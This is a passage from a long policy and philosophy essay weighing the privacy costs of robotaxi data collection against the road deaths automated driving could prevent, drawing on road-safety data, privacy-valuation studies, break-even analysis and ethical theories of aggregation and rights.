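In *Selling AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2019, Bailey and Erickson argue that promoters of self-driving cars use a "rhetoric of safety" that hides the alternatives. They cite John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, who predicted that the cars would prevent all of the 1.25 million road deaths then estimated worldwide. They object that his prediction assumes the cars would work as well on unmarked roads in India as in the countries that develop them. They add that American road deaths per person peaked in 1937 and total deaths in 1972.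 The long decline since then came from measures such as seat belts, airbags, better road layouts and campaigns against drunk driving.

Bailey and Erickson's preferred alternative is the Safe System approach, which started in Sweden, the Netherlands and Australia in the 1990s. It accepts that drivers will make mistakes and makes road designers responsible for keeping those mistakes from killing people, through lower speeds, roundabouts and roadside barriers. They cite an analysis of 53 countries in which those that had adopted the approach had the fewest road deaths per person and the fastest decline. In Minnesota, one of the first American states to adopt it, deaths fell by 40% over ten years. The comparison between countries cannot show how much of the difference in road deaths the approach caused, since governments that adopt it have probably been working on road safety in other ways too.

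Zipper objects that governments should choose the cheapest effective ways to prevent deaths. He argues that protected bike lanes, smaller vehicles and automatic speed limiters would save lives sooner and for much less money than replacing human drivers. He also points to Helsinki and Oslo, which have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist dying, although neither has robotaxis.

No one died on Helsinki's roads in the 12 months to July 2025, according to ACRS's *12 months fatality free in Helsinki*, a notice from an Australian road-safety association. If the city's nearly 700,000 residents faced the average American's risk, about 75 would die on the roads each year. Helsinki had lowered the speed limit from about 25 to 18 miles per hour in the centre and most residential areas, and Newser's *Speed Limits Apparently Help Quite a Bit in Helsinki* reports that the city installed 70 speed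 cameras to enforce the new limits. Roni Utriainen, a traffic engineer for the city, told the broadcaster DW that lower limits were a key measure but not sufficient alone, according to Times of Oman's *How Helsinki cut traffic deaths to zero with smart planning*. Helsinki has also rebuilt streets and made its crossings safer.

Luck may have helped. A city that averaged three deaths a year would still have no deaths in about one year in 20. But even three deaths a year would be a twenty-fifth of the American rate. Americans drive further and on faster roads than people in a compact city with good public transport, so most American places could not match Helsinki by copying its speed limits.

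Finland as a whole has not matched Helsinki either. In the first ten months of 2026, 151 people died on the country's roads, more than half of them travelling by car (Statistics Finland, *Tieliikenteessä kuoli 14 ihmistä lokakuussa 2026*, 2026). An 18 mph limit would not be practical on a rural highway. Robotaxis do not yet fill this gap, because Waymo has built its safety record on city streets with low speed limits, where Helsinki's methods also work best.

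Better equipment in human-driven cars could prevent some of the deaths on faster roads. A study published by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, found that driver-assistance features cut rear-end crashes with injuries by nearly 60% in cars from the 2021 to 2023 model years. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports larger benefits when a car combines several features, based on insurance data on Mazda cars. Like a robotaxi, a car with automatic braking can use its sensors without storing what they detect. But these features do not match full automation, as Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than even the newest human-driven cars.

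A defender of automated driving can reply that a country can use all of these measures together, and Zipper agrees, but automated driving then prevents fewer deaths. Suppose that safer streets cut deaths by 40%, as in Minnesota, and that automated driving would cut deaths by 80% with or without them. Out of every 100 deaths, automated driving alone would prevent 80. After the street changes, it would prevent 48 of the remaining 60. The combination would save 88 lives, but the benefit to weigh against the privacy costs of automated driving would be the 48 lives it adds.

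The defender can also reply that many of the alternatives are unpopular, and that a measure voters reject saves no lives. Zipper himself calls some of them "controversial", and some American states do not yet allow automatic traffic cameras. The EU requires speed assistance in new cars, but the 2019 regulation lets drivers switch it off and exceed the limit even when it is on. But this reply replaces the claim that saving the lives requires losing the privacy with the claim that drivers would rather have strangers filmed than slow down, which is a much weaker reason for the strangers to accept it. Zipper also worries that politicians will use the promise of robotaxis as an excuse to put off street changes, which could lead to more deaths.

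The third reply is that speed cameras record people too, and Helsinki installed 70 of them, so choosing another safety measure does not always avoid surveillance. But a typical speed camera stays in one place and photographs cars that break the limit. Waymo has 4,488 cars with up to 29 cameras each, or as many as 130,000 cameras in total, and they film everyone they pass. Other measures, such as roundabouts and narrower lanes, slow traffic without recording anybody.

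### The conflict that survives

Most of the conflict between privacy and automated driving comes from particular data practices rather than from the driving itself. A robotaxi has to detect strangers in order to drive, but it could delete its data on nearly all of them within seconds and drive just as well. Using data for advertising, keeping cabin recordings for long periods and giving data to police without a warrant add little or nothing to safety, so the lives the cars save don't justify these practices. Keeping some street video has the strongest safety justification, because it helps engineers train the software and find its faults, but a company can still blur most of that video and delete what it doesn't use.

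Waymo already films streets under British data-protection law, and it already blurs faces and deletes cabin video. A company might still say that it would not run its service under tighter privacy limits. If that were true, saving the lives would depend on accepting all of the company's data practices. But the company would need to explain which part of its cars' driving depends on the data that a particular limit would restrict.

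## Can deaths and privacy losses be measured on one scale?

When a use of data does improve safety, there is still a tradeoff between saving lives and protecting privacy. Cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies use to judge major regulations, would decide such cases by assigning dollar values to the lives saved and the privacy lost, then comparing the totals.

Economists have a standard way to price small changes in the risk of death, but their prices for privacy can differ more than tenfold depending on how they ask the question. An agency can partly get around this by working out how high the price of privacy would have to be to change its decision. Some philosophers, however, doubt that any such price exists.

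### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life is the total amount a population would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The value is therefore $10 million, though none of them has put a price on anyone's life. The U.S. Department of Transportation warns in *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) that the amount people would pay is proportional to the cut in risk only when the cut is small, because they don't have enough money to keep paying at the same rate for large ones.

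The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a web page since updated, gives a figure of $14.2 million for 2025. The figure comes from wages, since dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safer jobs that are otherwise similar. If workers earn an extra $900 a year for an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they accept risk at a rate of $9 million per expected death.

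In 2013 the department reviewed 15 wage studies that used a complete national count of deaths at work. It set six aside, two of them because their results were implausibly high, and averaged the other nine to get $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. It has since raised the figure in line with prices and incomes. The nine studies included estimates as far apart as $7.2 million and $12.8 million, so the department also asks analysts to repeat their calculations with a higher and a lower value. The method assumes that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are, but they may not.

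The department uses one value for everybody, whatever their age or income. This is a policy choice. Richer people would pay more for the same cut in risk, so an agency that used each group's willingness to pay would spend more on preventing crashes in rich suburbs than in poor ones. Comparing countries raises the same problem, because most road deaths happen where incomes are low, and the same method would give a much lower value for each life there.

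### Asking people what privacy is worth

Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, tested whether people put a stable price on privacy. Research assistants at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh offered women a gift card for filling in a short decoy survey. The researchers would link purchases made with a $12 card to the shopper's name, but not purchases made with a $10 card. Every shopper in the main groups could therefore have either anonymity or an extra $2.

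The groups differed only in their starting point. Some shoppers received one card and could swap it for the other. The rest chose between the two from a sheet that described one of them first.

| Starting point | Share who ended with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Already held the anonymous $10 card | 52.1% |
| Held neither, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Held neither, identified card described first | 26.7% |
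| Already held the identified $12 card | 9.7% |

Shoppers holding the anonymous card decided whether to sell their privacy for $2, while those holding the identified card decided whether to buy it for $2. If privacy had a fixed value to each person, about the same percentage of each group would have chosen the anonymous card, since the researchers assigned shoppers to the groups at random. Instead, about half of the first group refused to sell and about a tenth of the second were willing to buy. The order in which the cards were described had a weaker effect, which could more easily be due to chance. The shoppers evidently understood the offer, because 95.7% of a fifth group chose the anonymous card when it was also the more valuable one.

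The experiment was small, with 349 women in one mall and only $2 at stake. *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (Winegar and Sunstein, 2019), a survey of 2,416 Americans, found a similar gap with larger sums. The median person would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would demand $80 a month to give access to it. For many goods, people ask about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, but here the ratio was 16 to 1. By contrast, some studies of dangerous jobs have found that workers value small gains and small losses in safety at about the same rate.

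Because of this gap, cost-benefit analysis has no single price for privacy. Which amount to use depends on who has the right to begin with. If pedestrians are entitled not to be filmed, it is what they would accept to give that up, but if companies are entitled to film in public, it is what pedestrians would pay to stop them. The analyst must therefore assume an answer to much of the dispute before calculating anything.

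The value people place on privacy can also change as they lose it. Acquisti and colleagues suggest that people who feel they have little privacy come to value it less, and so give more of it away. Pedestrians surveyed ten years after robotaxis arrived might then put a low value on not being filmed, partly because the cars had already been filming them for years.

Some researchers take the low prices as evidence that people do not care much about privacy. Fuller surveyed Google's users and found that 86% would pay nothing for more privacy there. Prince and Wallsten, in *How Much is Privacy Worth Around the World and Across Platforms*, found that location data were among the least valuable to people in every country they surveyed. But the tests on phone records showed that location trails are easy to connect to a name, and most people asked to price them probably do not know this. Uncertainty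 may also explain why people who worry about privacy give it up so readily. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, tested whether they were yielding to temptation or responding sensibly to uncertainty, and his results favour uncertainty. If he is right, a low price mostly reflects how little people can tell about the risk.

Other people refuse to name any price. In *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets*, more than 40% of participants refused to price personal data under every condition, and the median price was about ten times the market price. Nielsen (2024) interprets this refusal as a sign of a taboo, and found it for data but not for paper. A taboo may also help explain the gap between buying and selling prices. Acquisti and colleagues report a suggestion by the marketing professor Shane Frederick that sellers ask for a lot to signal that their dignity is not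 for sale, while buyers offer little because they will not accept that they are entitled to only a middling level of privacy.

These studies concern people's dealings with companies and researchers, in which each person decides about their own data. None of them covered being filmed by a car in the street, where pedestrians make no such decision. The price an individual puts on their data also leaves out losses to the public, such as when sources stop meeting journalists. Winegar and Sunstein conclude that policymakers should give "little or no attention" to either kind of figure unless researchers first correct for people's biases and lack of information.

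### Break-even analysis

Leaving privacy out of the comparison because nobody can price it has the same effect as pricing it at zero. Break-even analysis avoids this by calculating how large an unmeasured cost would have to be to cancel a measured benefit. The US government's instructions to its agencies phrase this as a question: "how large would the value of the nonquantified costs need to be" before a rule did no net good? When the costs are known but the benefits are not, the instructions also allow an agency to calculate how small the benefits could be before they no longer outweighed the costs.

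The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) made the reverse calculation in its rule on airport body scanners, which can find explosives that metal detectors miss. TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016) put the scanners' cost at $204.57 million a year, almost all of it for staff, training and equipment. It then estimated the cost of a bomb on each of five types of aircraft. An Airbus A320 with 156 places, 85% full, would carry about 133 people. At $9.1 million per death, plus $97.9 million for the aircraft and the emergency response, the attack would cost about $1.3 billion, so the scanners would pay for themselves if they prevented one such attack every 6.4 years. Across the five types of aircraft, the break-even interval ranged from 5.25 to 23.5 years.

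That sum leaves out privacy, although people often cite the scanners as a case of weighing safety against privacy. *Comments of Jim Harper, John Mueller and Mark Stewart* (2013), submitted on behalf of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the proposed rule failed to account for privacy. TSA answered that it could not quantify "perceived privacy issues", that no commenter had offered a method for doing so, and that it had discussed the issues in words.

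One more step would have included privacy. If the scanners prevented one A320 attack every three years and scanned passengers 500 million times a year, the benefit would be about $435 million a year. Subtracting the cost of the scanners leaves $230 million, or 46 cents a scan. The rule would then be worthwhile if the average passenger valued the privacy lost in a scan at less than 46 cents. But the result depends almost entirely on the number of attacks prevented, which nobody knows. Automated driving is easier to assess because crashes are common enough to count.

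By then, Congress had reduced the privacy loss without assigning it a monetary value. A 2012 law required scanners to use software that replaces the image of each passenger's body with a generic outline, and every scanner in use has had it since May 2013.

Several petitioners challenged the rule. In *Competitive Enterprise Institute, et al. v. DHS* (2017), an unpublished judgment, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the complaint that TSA had given too little weight to privacy. The judges held that the agency had responded adequately and deferred to it on national security, so they did not assess whether its comparison was sound.

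The petitioners also argued that passengers who dislike the scanners might drive instead of flying, and that some of them would die on the road. One petitioner, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, converted TSA's break-even result into 20 to 21 lives a year. It argued that the extra road deaths would exceed this even if its estimate of how many travellers would switch to driving were eight times too high. TSA replied that it had seen no credible evidence that scanners put people off flying, and that the study behind the claim predated the scanners.

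The evidence for CEI's figure was thin, but the reasoning also applies to robotaxis. Someone who avoids a robotaxi because of the cabin cameras and drives home tired loses the safety benefit. Better privacy protection could therefore save lives, and an analyst who treats privacy only as something given up for safety will miss this.

### Halving American road deaths

About 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, and 39,254 in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. Automated driving would halve the 2025 toll, saving 18,320 lives a year, if it replaced five-eighths of all driving, cut the risk of death in that driving by 80% and caused no extra travel. At $14.2 million each, those lives are worth about $260 billion. The country had 341.8 million people in July 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's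 *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026), so the gain is about $760 per resident per year, or about $815 with the 2024 toll.

Halving road deaths would cut the average resident's risk of dying on the road by about 1 in 18,700 a year. If preventing one death is valued at $14.2 million, that reduction is worth about $760 a year to each resident. The average resident would have to value the lost privacy at more than $760 a year to cancel the gain.

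That is about $2 a day, and many people would probably put up with being filmed for less. But the survey prices fall on both sides of the threshold. The median amount respondents would pay for privacy is $5 a month, or $60 a year, far below the threshold, while the median they would demand to give it up is $80 a month, or $960 a year, well above it. Estimating a national total also requires the average, which a minority with very high demands could push far above the median.

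The threshold is much lower for a single data practice, because the relevant benefit is only the safety gain that the practice adds. If keeping unblurred street video for a year supplied 1% of the total gain, or about 183 lives, the threshold would fall to about $7.60 per resident a year, or 2 cents a day. Even if data privacy as a whole were worth only $60 a year to each resident, the privacy loss would outweigh the safety benefit if people lost more than about an eighth of that privacy. One percent is a generous guess for some practices, such as using riders' data for advertising, which has a threshold of about zero.

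Today's threshold is also low because the fleets are small. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year. Human drivers would have about two deaths over that distance. Preventing both would be worth roughly $31 million, or about $3 per person per year if ten million people live where the cars run.

The example leaves out benefits that would raise the threshold, including the hours passengers get back, the freedom gained by people who cannot drive, and prevented injuries. Going by Waymo's own figures, its cars prevent about 40 crashes with serious injury or death a year at the present pace. The example also leaves out costs that would lower the threshold, including the price of the cars, the loss of drivers' jobs and any extra traffic. Privacy losses then have to outweigh only the benefits that remain after these costs.

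An average also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. An average loss of $760 could mean that everyone is mildly annoyed every day, or that a few people suffer stalking or wrongful arrest while nearly everyone else loses nothing. The calculation treats these cases as the same. It also assumes that small losses to many people may be added together, which many philosophers deny. Some of the grave harms don't need a separate price. If a leaked trip record leads to a murder, that death belongs in the sum at $14.2 million, like any other. Break-even analysis doesn't settle the value of the remaining harms, including the deterrence of lawful behaviour and the power that an archive gives its owner.

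### Lives and privacy without a common unit

Someone might object that no amount of surveying could find the missing price, because lives and privacy are too different. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. He also thinks that refusing to trade some things for money is part of valuing them properly. Many people would be indignant at an offer of cash to leave their spouse for a month, yet would take a well-paid job that kept them away as long. Similarly, the people who refused to price their data may find a direct offer of money insulting, even though they hand data over every day in exchange for a service.

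To test whether deaths and privacy losses can be measured on one scale, suppose a city must choose between two rules for robotaxi companies. One lets them keep street video for a year, and the other makes them delete it after a day. The city council expects the first rule to prevent three more deaths over a decade, but its members cannot say that either rule is better. Now suppose the first rule would prevent four more deaths instead. If the two rules had been exactly equal, this improvement would make the first one better. So if the members still cannot say which is better, the rules were not equal before.

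The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts that result but denies that such options cannot be compared. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) she argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Her example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the more creative. Neither seems better, and a slightly more creative Mozart would not clearly be the more creative of the two. She then imagines a row of sculptors, each a little less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one. Mozart is more creative than the hopeless one, so those two can be compared. Chang thinks one small step along the row cannot make a comparison impossible, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo.

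The same argument applies to the two rules. If keeping video for a year saved 1,000 lives a year, hardly anyone would insist on deletion. If we lower that number one life at a time, no single step makes the lives and the privacy impossible to compare. On Chang's view, the break-even point is therefore a range rather than a single number. Keeping the video is clearly better above that range, and deleting it is clearly better below. Within the range, a few more or fewer deaths don't settle the matter, and the council has to decide what sort of city it wants.

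Critics doubt the argument because it resembles the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap, where many seemingly harmless steps lead to a false conclusion. The philosopher John Broome instead explains hard cases by vagueness. He thinks it can be indeterminate which option is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. A simpler explanation is that the council may hesitate because it doesn't know how often stored video harms anyone. This is very plausible, given how thin the evidence on privacy harm is. Better evidence would narrow the band of hard cases if ignorance is the cause, but not if the values really are on a par.

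Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that societies routinely choose between values such as safety and privacy. Helsinki relies partly on speed cameras, which some American states do not allow. Each choice implies a rate of exchange between safety and other things, including privacy, and these defenders think it is better to calculate that rate than to hide it. Courts compare rights without giving them a monetary value, for example by grading each interference as light, moderate or serious, as the German legal theorist Robert Alexy proposes.

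The reply shows that people can choose sensibly between lives and privacy, but that is consistent with Raz's view that people choose reasonably between incommensurable options throughout their lives. Making a choice also doesn't prove that a common scale guided it. The rates implied by different laws vary widely, and legislators may have been thinking about cost or reelection.

If Raz is right, neither critics nor advocates of automated driving can say in a close case whether the deaths or the loss of privacy is worse. Advocates can still rely on the fifth premise, that the loss of privacy is less bad than the deaths, when thousands of lives depend on a practice, but not when the practice might save one or two.

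## Can many small losses outweigh fewer deaths?

Break-even analysis assumes that small privacy losses to many people can be added together and weighed against deaths. Philosophers call combining people's claims in this way aggregation. If aggregation is sound, enough small privacy losses can outweigh a death. Otherwise, the number of people filmed doesn't matter, and an advocate of automated driving need only show that dying is worse for one person than being filmed is for another.

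### The transmitter room

The best-known example against aggregation is in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), in a passage that Bertram reproduces in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for 15 minutes, which would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match with up to an hour left. Jones's injury will get no worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching. Bertram doubted that most people would agree.

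Scanlon's reason comes from contractualism, his theory of right and wrong. Its main rival, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, is utilitarianism. A utilitarian chooses whatever produces the most total well-being. A contractualist asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act, and people may object only to what the principle does to someone in their own position. Each viewer can complain about missing 15 minutes of football, but no viewer suffers the combined loss of a million viewers. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis, who says of the combined pain of two people with equally intense toothaches that "no one suffers it".

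If Jones stands for someone who will otherwise die in a crash, and the viewers stand for pedestrians whom robotaxis film, then preventing the death takes priority however many pedestrians are filmed. This is the simplest argument for putting lives first, and it does not require assigning a value to privacy. But it applies only where the loss of privacy is necessary to prevent the death, so it does not justify recordings that add nothing to safety.

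### Counting deaths against deaths

John Taurek, in *Should the Numbers Count?*, doubts that numbers matter even when lives are at stake on both sides. He imagines six people who will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people think the drug's owner must save the five. Taurek holds only that the owner may save David instead, as Pomona College's *Do Numbers Count?* (2021) explains. An owner who wanted to show equal concern for all six could toss a coin, which gives each of them an even chance. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*, objects that people have argued as if the coin and saving the greater number were the only options, and defends a position in between.

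If Taurek is right, the 1.16 million road deaths a year don't add up to a stronger reason to act than the reason to save any one person. This doesn't help the privacy critic much, because the privacy losses of filmed pedestrians don't add up either, and each person who dies loses far more than each person filmed. Taurek's argument matters more when a government chooses between two safety measures, since it would leave the government free to choose the one that saves fewer people.

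Scanlon avoids this result with a tie-breaking argument. Suppose a rescuer can save either of two strangers with equal claims. If a third stranger joins one side and the rescuer still treats the choice as a tie, the rescuer has ignored the newcomer. So when the strongest claims on both sides are equal, the rescuer should save the greater number. This argument allows a contractualist to weigh deaths against deaths without weighing missed football against a death. Rüger notes that philosophers contest the argument, though he accepts its conclusion.

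### Headaches and speed limits

In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross defends full aggregation. He accepts that some finite number of mild headaches would justify killing an innocent person if nothing else could stop the headaches, though he knows how bad this sounds.

Norcross argues for this in small steps. Some number of severe mutilations is worse than one death, some number of slightly lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations, and so on through broken and sprained ankles down to headaches. If "worse than" carries over from step to step, a vast number of headaches is worse than a death. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a step that fails. They might say that one death is worse than the mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, which he thinks nobody can honestly believe. A similar series could start with death, pass through years of wrongful imprisonment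 and the exposure of a secret, and end with being filmed once.

Norcross then argues that a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many American lives each year, yet most people don't think the country is obliged to impose one. They accept deaths for the sake of many people's convenience. Morris (2011) cites an estimate that the repeal of the federal 55 mph limit in 1995 led to 12,545 deaths by 2005, or more than 1,100 a year.

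Norcross considers eight differences that might make the speed limit acceptable but killing to cure headaches wrong, and rejects them all. One is that nobody can identify the people who die because of higher limits, but a governor who bombed a city to kill its last few survivors would do wrong without knowing who they were. Another is that drivers choose to take the risk, but children don't, and many adults have no other way to reach a shop or a doctor. A third is that the government only lets people die and does not kill them. Norcross replies with the case of Fred, who passes a drowning baby while hurrying to catch a train with the only cure for a town's headaches. If Fred walks on, he only lets the baby die, but hardly anyone would excuse him.

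This shows that common opinion is inconsistent, but it doesn't show which half to give up. Someone could decide that we do have a duty to set a 50 mph limit. Norcross answers that the same reasoning would then support 40, 30, or a ban on private cars. Gregory Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, offers a less drastic way to put safety first. He argues that avoiding serious physical harm has priority over providing benefits, because such harm damages a person's ability to pursue almost any aim. His argument counts heavily against trading lives for travel time, but less clearly against trading them for privacy, which also protects people's ability to run their own lives.

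Automated driving turns the trade-off behind speed limits, between travel time and safety, into a design decision. *Ethics of Technology Needs More Political Philosophy*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of left turns across oncoming traffic. Each turn carries a negligible risk, but across a whole fleet the turns add up to a significant number of expected injuries, which the company could avoid by sending its cars round the block. A company that allows the turns accepts those injuries to save time. Anyone who approves of that trade-off but gives no weight to privacy has to explain why small losses of time add up and small losses of privacy don't.

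If Norcross is right, privacy losses can outweigh deaths in principle. But the break-even sum of about $2 a day for every American suggests that the total loss would have to be very large to outweigh a halving of road deaths.

### Adding only claims that are close enough

Many people would rather save one person from dying than cure any number of headaches, but would let one person die to save a large enough number from paralysis. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve defends a principle that fits both judgments. A person's claim to help is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it. The decision-maker then adds up the claims that count, giving more weight to stronger ones, and chooses the side with the larger total.

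In *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do*, Voorhoeve proposes a test for whether a loss is strong enough to add up against a life. The test compares one person facing the smaller loss with one person facing death. If the first would have a duty to bear the loss to save the other's life, losses of that kind never add up against a life. Anyone should put up with a sore throat to save a stranger, so sore throats don't add up. Lost arms do, because nobody has a duty to give up an arm.

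Someone who could save a stranger's life by letting a taxi company film them on the way to work would be wrong to refuse. By this test, no number of people each being filmed once can outweigh a death. But a woman hiding from a violent former husband could refuse to let a company publish where she lives, and so could a dissident who would face years in prison if found. Harms like theirs would count, so whether saving lives comes first would depend on how many such harms a fleet causes, which nobody has measured.

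Repeated filming of the same person is a harder case, as with Parfit's harmless torturers. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) accepts that small effects can add up within a single life even if they don't add up between lives. It is less obvious that someone must hand over a lifelong record of their movements to save one stranger, although many people would think they must.

Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) raises a serious objection to Voorhoeve's principle. Suppose Group A contains one dying person, Group B contains ten people facing a severe impairment, and the principle favours Group B. Now add ten people facing a mild impairment to each group. The additions are identical, so they should make no difference. But if a claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim on the other side, the mild claims in Group A count, because they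 compete with severe impairments, and those in Group B don't, because they compete with a death. The principle could then switch to favouring Group A for no good reason. Tomlin also considers measuring every claim against the strongest claim on either side, but thinks this too leads to results few people would accept.

Robotaxis raise this problem directly, because both sides are mixed. The safety side includes deaths, injuries and bruises, and the privacy side includes a few grave harms and a great many slight ones. If the worst privacy harm were a lost job, the principle might count a bruise in favour of the cars and ignore an equally minor loss of privacy. Kirsten Mann defends Voorhoeve against Tomlin in *The relevance view* and continues the work in her doctoral thesis, *The Relevance View* (2026). Until its defenders agree on how to treat mixed groups, the principle is most useful for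 simple comparisons, such as one death against many people being filmed briefly.

### Before the crash and after it

The comparison so far has been between a person who dies and a person on camera. That comparison is ex post, meaning that people's claims depend on the harm they end up suffering. In an ex ante comparison, their claims depend on the risk they face beforehand, which makes the two claims much closer in size.

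Johann Frick defends the ex ante approach in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). In his main case, as Rüger describes it, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg of each child. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying. Judged ex post, the paralysing vaccine is better, because someone will almost certainly die under the other, and death is worse than a paralysed leg. But a parent thinking only of their own child would choose the risky vaccine. If full health rates 10, a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for every child. Frick thinks it can therefore be justified even to the children who die, since it was the best choice for each of them when the doctors had to choose. Scanlon originally defended an ex post view but has since changed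 his position and credited Frick.

Road crashes kill 1.16 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people each year. The average person's risk is therefore about 1 in 7,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 100 over 70 years. Converting this risk into time makes it easier to compare with a loss of privacy. If road deaths shorten victims' lives by 40 years on average, each person loses about two days of expected life a year.

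| Deaths prevented | Cut in each person's yearly risk | Expected life gained each year |
|---|---|---|
| All road deaths worldwide | 1 in 7,000 | 2 days |
| Half of American road deaths | 1 in 18,700 | 19 hours |
| One data practice supplying 1% of that American gain | 1 in 1.9 million | 11 minutes |
| The two deaths a year that Waymo might prevent at its early 2026 pace, among ten million residents | 1 in 5 million | 4 minutes |

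Both sides can use these figures. An advocate can argue that most people would rather have the 19 hours of expected life than avoid being filmed, so a fleet that halved road deaths would be in nearly everyone's own interest, and no one's claim would have to outweigh anyone else's. A critic can reply that, on this reasoning, a death can no longer be treated as a claim that outweighs every privacy loss. If a data practice offers each person 11 minutes of expected life a year, a reasonable person could prefer not to have their data kept.

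The ex ante approach also explains why fast roads may be acceptable even though killing someone to cure headaches is not. Most people who face the extra risk also save time. Norcross objects that some victims gain nothing, such as pedestrians and people who breathe the extra pollution, so the explanation covers most of the deaths but not all.

Some people have much more at stake than the average person, and on Frick's view we should satisfy the strongest individual claim. In an example that Rüger discusses, a mine owner can either rescue Jones, who is trapped and will otherwise die, or spend the money on safety work that would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones, because no other miner faces anything like certain death. Now suppose that stored street video gives the woman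 in hiding a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being killed. Her claim is about 19 times as strong as anyone's claim to the safety gain from halving American road deaths, so on Frick's view the country would have to protect her even if that meant forgoing the chance to save more than 18,000 lives a year.

Frick would not go that far. He accepts that the owner should let Jones die if the money could save enough lives instead, perhaps 20 by protecting 1,000 miners, and he justifies this by adding a concern for total well-being. Rüger replies that defenders of the ex post approach could add the same concern, so it gives Frick no advantage. In practice, the woman's claim supports deleting the video rather than stopping the cars.

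Rüger's main objection is a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass and kill the person inside, or shoot at the 25 stronger boxes, whose splinters will disfigure the people inside for life. If you can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. With a disfigured life rated 9.5 out of 10, killing one gives every hostage an expected value of 9.62, and disfiguring 25 gives them 9.52. The ex ante approach therefore favours the killing. With 20 hostages, the same calculation favours disfigurement, so whether someone dies depends on how many others would suffer minor injuries. Rüger thinks this is the kind of aggregation that contractualists set out to avoid.

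The objection applies to road deaths because, as with the opaque boxes, nobody knows in advance who will die. But the ex post approach has a problem at least as bad. A robotaxi fleet will eventually kill someone, just as human drivers do, and that person's complaint would be as strong as any. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma in which objections based on actual outcomes make most public policy hard to justify, while objections based on expected outcomes may leave nothing to distinguish contractualism from cost-benefit analysis. Barbara Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that the contractualist rules either amount to aggregation under another name or would forbid all action if applied to everyday risks.

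### Different victims

Automated cars could reduce road deaths overall and still kill some people who would otherwise have lived. The philosopher Patrick Lin makes this point in *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars*, an essay for *Wired*. If the cars halved 32,000 American road deaths, they might do it by saving 20,000 people and being involved in 4,000 new deaths. In an extreme case, they might save all 32,000 and kill 31,000 others. That would still be a net gain of 1,000 lives, but Lin thinks people would hesitate to accept it.

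Lin answers that today's victims are mostly victims by chance, so there is no special reason why they should be the ones who die, and that nobody has a right never to be in an accident. The ex ante approach gives a similar answer. If everyone's risk falls, the company can tell a new victim's family that the cars had made that person safer too. Waymo's injury record supports that claim for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

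That answer is too easy in the extreme case, where each person's risk would fall by only about 3% and the company would have caused 31,000 deaths. It also leaves open what the company owes afterwards. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante approach cannot explain why victims of useful but risky activities should receive reasonable compensation. Likewise, showing that the cars were a good bet for someone who then suffers a grave privacy harm does not explain why anyone should repair the damage.

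### Rights that limit the total

Every view so far compares what people stand to gain and lose. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), instead treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person, however much good it would do. On this view, it is wrong to violate one person's right even to prevent five similar violations by others. So if pedestrians have a right not to be recorded, a company may not record them to save lives, even if the deaths are far worse than the recordings.

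Nozick left open whether moral constraints can be broken to avert a catastrophe, and many philosophers who believe in constraints think they can. An example from Norcross shows why. A bomb will kill all of humanity unless Jane shoots Dick, an absent-minded man who has wandered into the area where his presence will set it off. Hardly anyone thinks Jane must not shoot him.

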